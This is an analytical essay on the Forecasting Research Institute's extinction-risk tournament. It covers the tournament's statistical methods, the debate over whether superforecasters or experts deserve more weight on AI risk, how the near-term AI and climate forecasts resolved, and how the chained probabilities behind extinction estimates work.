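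Some shorter questions had definitions that participants could reasonably read as odd. One asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. If Bostrom said nothing clear, a panel would guess what he thought. McCluskey considered this close to a good question, and worried mainly about what would happen if experts abandoned the concept of AGI or if an AI catastrophe killed them all. The definition of "human" mattered greatly in a question about future births. McCluskey saw a 50% chance of reaching 30 billion, but would have answered something nearer to 10⁵⁰ if the definition had included transhuman beings who might descend from us.

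### The reviewers and the statistics

The Unjournal's reviewers criticised the statistics as well as the design. A summary of their criticisms is quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison of the study's 2023 and 2025 versions that the AI model Claude wrote for The Unjournal. According to the summary, the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, the methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate, and FRI had not performed statistical inference or estimated measures of dependence. The reviewers also noted a lack of training. FRI's recruitment notice had promised a general training module, but the 2022 proposal had called for practice at judging probabilities below 1%.

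FRI calculated the disputed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the participants' answers and measuring how much the median varies. With 88 superforecasters, a 95% interval for the median runs roughly from the 35th lowest answer to the 54th. The 30 most worried people could all raise their estimates to 50% without changing the interval. Rounding narrows the interval further, because many people choose the same round number near the middle.

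The interval can therefore be narrow even when forecasters disagree widely. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them initially gave 21.9%. The interval also doesn't show how sure each forecaster was.

Even the confidence interval for the median could be too narrow, because participants read their teammates' forecasts and sometimes copied them. The 88 answers therefore contain less information than 88 independent ones, and a bootstrap that treats each person as independent would not account for this.

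The choice of average also affects the reported forecast. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%. The median would be the same however worried the tenth person was, whereas a single careless answer can dominate the mean. Given the baffling answers that participants reported, FRI had a good reason to prefer the median, but a reader deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction might want to see both.

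*Deep Analysis* found that the journal version kept the same medians and bootstrapped intervals and added no formal analysis of attrition. The journal version did add links to the data and a discussion of the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts over several rounds. In the XPT, participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. Karger and colleagues now say that this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to abandon a position they have not defended in public. *Deep Analysis* treats that remark as a partial answer to the reviewers' question about anchoring, but the reviewers were asking about anchoring on the earlier estimates participants were shown, which is different from attachment to a position they had defended in public.

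The Unjournal's evaluations may not have prompted any of these changes, because the journal had its own reviewers and accepted the paper only about three months after the evaluations appeared. The authors did not reply to The Unjournal in writing. The journal version also dropped a section on next steps, which described FRI's plan to find and test better ways of eliciting low probabilities.

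## Whose forecasts deserve more weight?

In "The Extinction Tournament", an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether anyone may respond to forecasts from so many experts and superforecasters with "yeah, okay, but I disagree". Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, while the tournament's estimates ran from about 0.3% to 5%. The essay compares people who overrule experts to an airline passenger who wants to take over from the pilot. Few people would side with the passenger, so Alexander needed a reason to think the tournament was different.

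Alexander moved only part of the way towards the tournament's figures, partly because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before. This might include some of the "AI experts", since Alexander didn't know what they worked on and it could have been something like building robot arms. A couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a clever person to learn the arguments well. Alexander had also heard the sceptics' arguments many times and thought them poor. One commenter thought Alexander had moved by about the right amount, and another wanted a much bigger change.

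### Is a forecaster like a pilot?

Several commenters rejected the comparison because pilots land tens of millions of flights a year and very rarely fail, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. One commenter instead compared the panel to Jim Cramer, a television stock-picker who knows far more about shares than most viewers but whose picks, the commenter said, do no better than chance.

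This is a good reason to trust the panel less than we would trust a pilot, but it doesn't support Alexander's 33%, because Alexander has no record on extinction either. Another commenter concluded, more consistently, that the question may be unpredictable. Even so, anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention has to assume some rough figure for the risk.

The superforecasters do have a record on short-run questions. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum post, argues that everyone should therefore revise their views on AI, because Tetlock's earlier work had shown that superforecasters predict much better than domain experts. Someone replied that other excellent forecasters were far more worried, including Samotsvety, a group with a strong record on relevant questions. So forecasters with good records can give high estimates, but that is weak evidence that the high estimates are right, because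 a reader who already knows everyone's answers can find a good forecaster to support almost any figure.

### Had the sceptics understood the arguments?

One participant recalled that their team had raised many possible routes to extinction, including through AI, and that the organisers had handed out estimates by Ord and other worried writers. The participant also pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where they could hardly have avoided the subject. This is a fair answer to Alexander for the experts, but a much weaker one for the superforecasters, because only 9% of them, about eight people, had attended a meetup.

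A better answer comes from a participant whom McCluskey had partly persuaded. This person had thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, but came to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. McCluskey suspected that they had other objections they had not got round to describing. They later joined FRI's follow-up project as a sceptic, and then listed about a dozen of these objections under Alexander's essay.

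Another commenter, who had a doctorate in machine learning and took part as a superforecaster, argued that even if every government conspired to exterminate humanity, they would lack the means. The commenter also argued that AI would probably be slow to gain control of the physical economy, since personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and that Alexander had assumed a single AI when several might compete. Those arguments may be wrong, but both commenters had clearly considered the case for worry and rejected it.

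They are only two people, and they chose to speak up. McCluskey met many superforecasters who regarded recent AI progress as more of the same decades-old hype, and he could not get them to look closely. So Alexander was probably right about some of the sceptics. However, better-informed sceptics in the follow-up project hardly changed their estimates, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments was not the main reason for the low figures.

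### Acting on one estimate and keeping another

Alexander also suggested a compromise in which people could generally act on the outside view, which here means giving weight to what other informed people think, while keeping their own inside-view estimate intact. Keeping that estimate helps prevent the same opinion from being counted twice. Suppose Alexander's estimate is 33%, the panel's is 1%, and Alexander publishes only the average, 17%. A reader who then averages 17% with the panel's 1% gets 9%, having counted the panel twice and given Alexander's own judgement a weight of a quarter.

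The compromise does not settle how much weight the panel should get. One commenter suggested that people decide by asking how AI differs from subjects on which they normally defer. Their own reason for not deferring was that experts had been raising their estimates of AI risk slowly and predictably for a decade. If so, that is a good reason, because someone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. But the trend was not universal, since the tournament's superforecasters grew more sceptical as they discussed AI. McCluskey was more impressed by the leading AI researchers who had changed their minds since the tournament, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, than by anything in the results.

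For some decisions, it hardly matters whose forecasts get more weight. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. At the end of the tournament, FRI also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, and superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have thought AI risk was neglected, even though they considered extinction from AI very unlikely.

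### Who counted as an expert?

McCluskey had the impression that FRI classed applicants as experts if they had any respectable publication on one of the dangers. McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt as well informed about AI risk as any of the experts. McCluskey doubted that FRI had the money or prestige to attract the very best people, but thought the experts would probably do better than pundits and politicians, though perhaps not by a large margin.

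A software engineer who had signed up after seeing the tournament mentioned on Alexander's blog described a similar experience. Because they had no forecasting experience, they assumed that FRI had counted them as an expert. They had worked with machine-learning systems for years but could not see why that made them a specialist in long-run risks to humanity. The commenter with the doctorate in machine learning, however, counted as a superforecaster. Since the two groups were not sorted by what their members knew about AI, the gap between their forecasts cannot show how much technical knowledge changes a person's estimate.

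The participant who denied being a real superforecaster may also have been wrong about their label. FRI's definition, in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, requires a record of accuracy in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project. A person without one would more likely have been placed among the experts, as the engineer assumed. In that case, the participant's account would cast doubt on the experts' credentials, not the superforecasters'. Another participant suspected that FRI had not selected superforecasters very strictly. FRI could settle the matter by publishing how many of them had a formal record.

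Critics on the other side think that the share of experts with ties to effective altruism inflated the group's estimates. The effect could in principle be large. If every expert who had attended an effective altruism meetup gave a higher figure than every expert who had not, the group's median would match the answer of a non-attender who was more worried than about 86% of the other non-attenders. The real effect must be smaller, and FRI could measure it by publishing separate medians for attenders and non-attenders. But the comparison would be hard to interpret. Some people attend these meetups because they have concluded that AI is dangerous, so leaving out attenders would exclude those people for their conclusions.

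Commenters also suspected the experts of bias, because people who study a danger for a living need others to take it seriously and are more likely to have chosen the field because it worried them. Someone else saw a motive for underestimating the risk, since a person who accepts that extinction is likely may feel obliged to change career, which few people want to do. Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters might not know enough about the subject, or that the experts might be biased. Motives alone are not enough to establish which group is right, since either could be biased and still be correct.

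### Technical or political knowledge?

Readers of FRI's write-up on AI also disagreed about which knowledge is relevant. One argued that experts matter more in AI than in foreign affairs, where superforecasters had reportedly done better than intelligence analysts. In this reader's view, most educated people have followed politics for years and understand it passably well, and forecasters can calculate base rates from many past elections and wars. AI is more technical, and the dangerous systems do not exist yet, so outsiders have less to base a forecast on.

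Another reader answered that a forecast of extinction from AI is partly a geopolitical forecast, because an AI that set out to destroy humanity would have to win some kind of struggle. Software developers, the reader argued, have no special knowledge of wars or future weapons. The reader would take an AI researcher's predictions about AI development seriously, but not a prediction that an AI could build all-powerful nanomachines within a month.

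These arguments concern different parts of the same forecast. Technical knowledge helps forecasters predict how soon AI will have dangerous abilities, and political or military knowledge helps them predict what would happen next. But someone can have technical knowledge without having thought about extinction. During the tournament, one participant asked AI experts about it at a conference, and one of them replied that people would simply turn a dangerous system off.

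### How the near-term forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results for 38 questions, which give some evidence on the technical part. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
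| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four results by the superforecasters' and multiplying the ratios gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes that the results were independent. They are far from independent, because general progress in language models helped with all four. If they count as a single surprise, the groups' average probabilities favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

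On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts predicted more change than the superforecasters on all these questions, so they were more accurate on AI, where change came fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it came slowly.

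Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This small gap undermines the claim that superforecasters deserve more trust because experts are bad at prediction. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

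Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend. This supports Alexander's reluctance to dismiss the panel altogether, since a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than a single member's.

Participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their estimates of the various risks, so it gives no reason to prefer either the less worried forecasters or the more worried ones. But this does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

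Questions that resolve in 2030 may show more clearly which group is more accurate. The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### The cost of the largest training run

Participants forecast how much money the largest AI experiment would use for computing by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. Alexander noticed that OpenAI seemed to have spent about $60 million training GPT-4, released in March 2023. That estimate was uncertain, but if it was roughly right, spending had passed the superforecasters' median more than a year before the deadline.

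The forecasts for 2030 are stranger, because the experts cut their median from $10 billion to $180 million after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Participants who gave low figures argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting back, and that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. They also expected a shortage of text to limit the size of language models.

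By July 2023, McCluskey had seen an estimate of as much as $150 million for a model that Anthropic was developing, which was close to the $180 million that the experts had forecast for the largest experiment in 2030. Spending would grow by less than 20% a year if it rose from $65 million at the end of 2024 to $180 million in 2030. It would have to more than double every year to reach the experts' original forecast of $10 billion. McCluskey's own forecast was $12 billion.

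Both sides made this mistake. McCluskey had thought the question one of the few that might show this decade which side was right, but their forecasts for 2030 were similar, at $100 million for the sceptics and $156 million for the participants worried about AI. Few AI specialists may have answered, as only two did on the related question about the size of training runs, so one or two people could have caused much of the drop. Still, discussion brought the groups closer together and apparently made the experts' forecast worse. More agreement on extinction would not necessarily have meant more accuracy either, though some critics treat the lack of it as the tournament's great failure.

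The error could also affect other forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the answers with the spending figures in a separate model of AI progress. Using such low growth in a model like this would tend to produce later dates for advanced AI.

One reason to be cautious about these early results is that the sceptics' mistakes about spending tend to come to light before the enthusiasts' do. A forecast that costs will stay low is proved wrong as soon as one company spends more, but a forecast of high costs can't be proved wrong until the deadline.

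### From AI progress to extinction

Suppose a reader trusts the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally, which gives an average of about 1.7%. If the benchmark results favour the specialists by 2.5 to 1, the weighted average rises to about 2.3%. At 65 to 1 it is just under 3%. It cannot exceed 3%, far below Alexander's 33%, because the calculation only shifts weight between two groups that both gave low figures. The calculation also assumes that a group's advantage in forecasting test scores carries over in full to judging extinction risk, which the near-zero correlations don't support.

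The superforecasters' expectation of slow AI progress only partly explains their low estimates. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when FRI asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Even with that assumption, their estimate was lower than the specialists' estimate without it. They also doubted that AI would transform the economy. Their median estimate for the chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% at least once by 2100 was 2.75%, compared with 25% for the experts.

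The sceptic whom McCluskey had partly persuaded illustrated this with a list of 12 steps, from the invention of AGI through advances in robotics and political acceptance to an AI able to kill everyone before people could respond. If each step has a 70% chance, the total risk is about 1.4%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 28%. The sceptic could be completely wrong about the first three steps, which concern how capable AI becomes. Even if those steps are certain to happen, the risk rises from 1.4% to only about 4% when the other nine stay at 70%.

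The sceptic admitted that some steps become more likely once others have happened. Very capable AI might speed up work on robotics, so if AI turns out to be more capable than expected, several of the later probabilities should rise too. The list also describes only one route to disaster. Another commenter suggested that less capable AI could wipe people out as a weapon in a great-power war, or that leaders might follow an AI's bad advice into a crisis. Adding such routes would raise the total probability.

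A person can be badly wrong about AI progress and still become less worried. The software engineer who had signed up through Alexander's blog put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% during the tournament, and was then shocked by ChatGPT's abilities. The engineer later lowered the estimate to between 2% and 2.5%, because language models seemed to show that an AI could be very capable without pursuing dangerous goals of its own.
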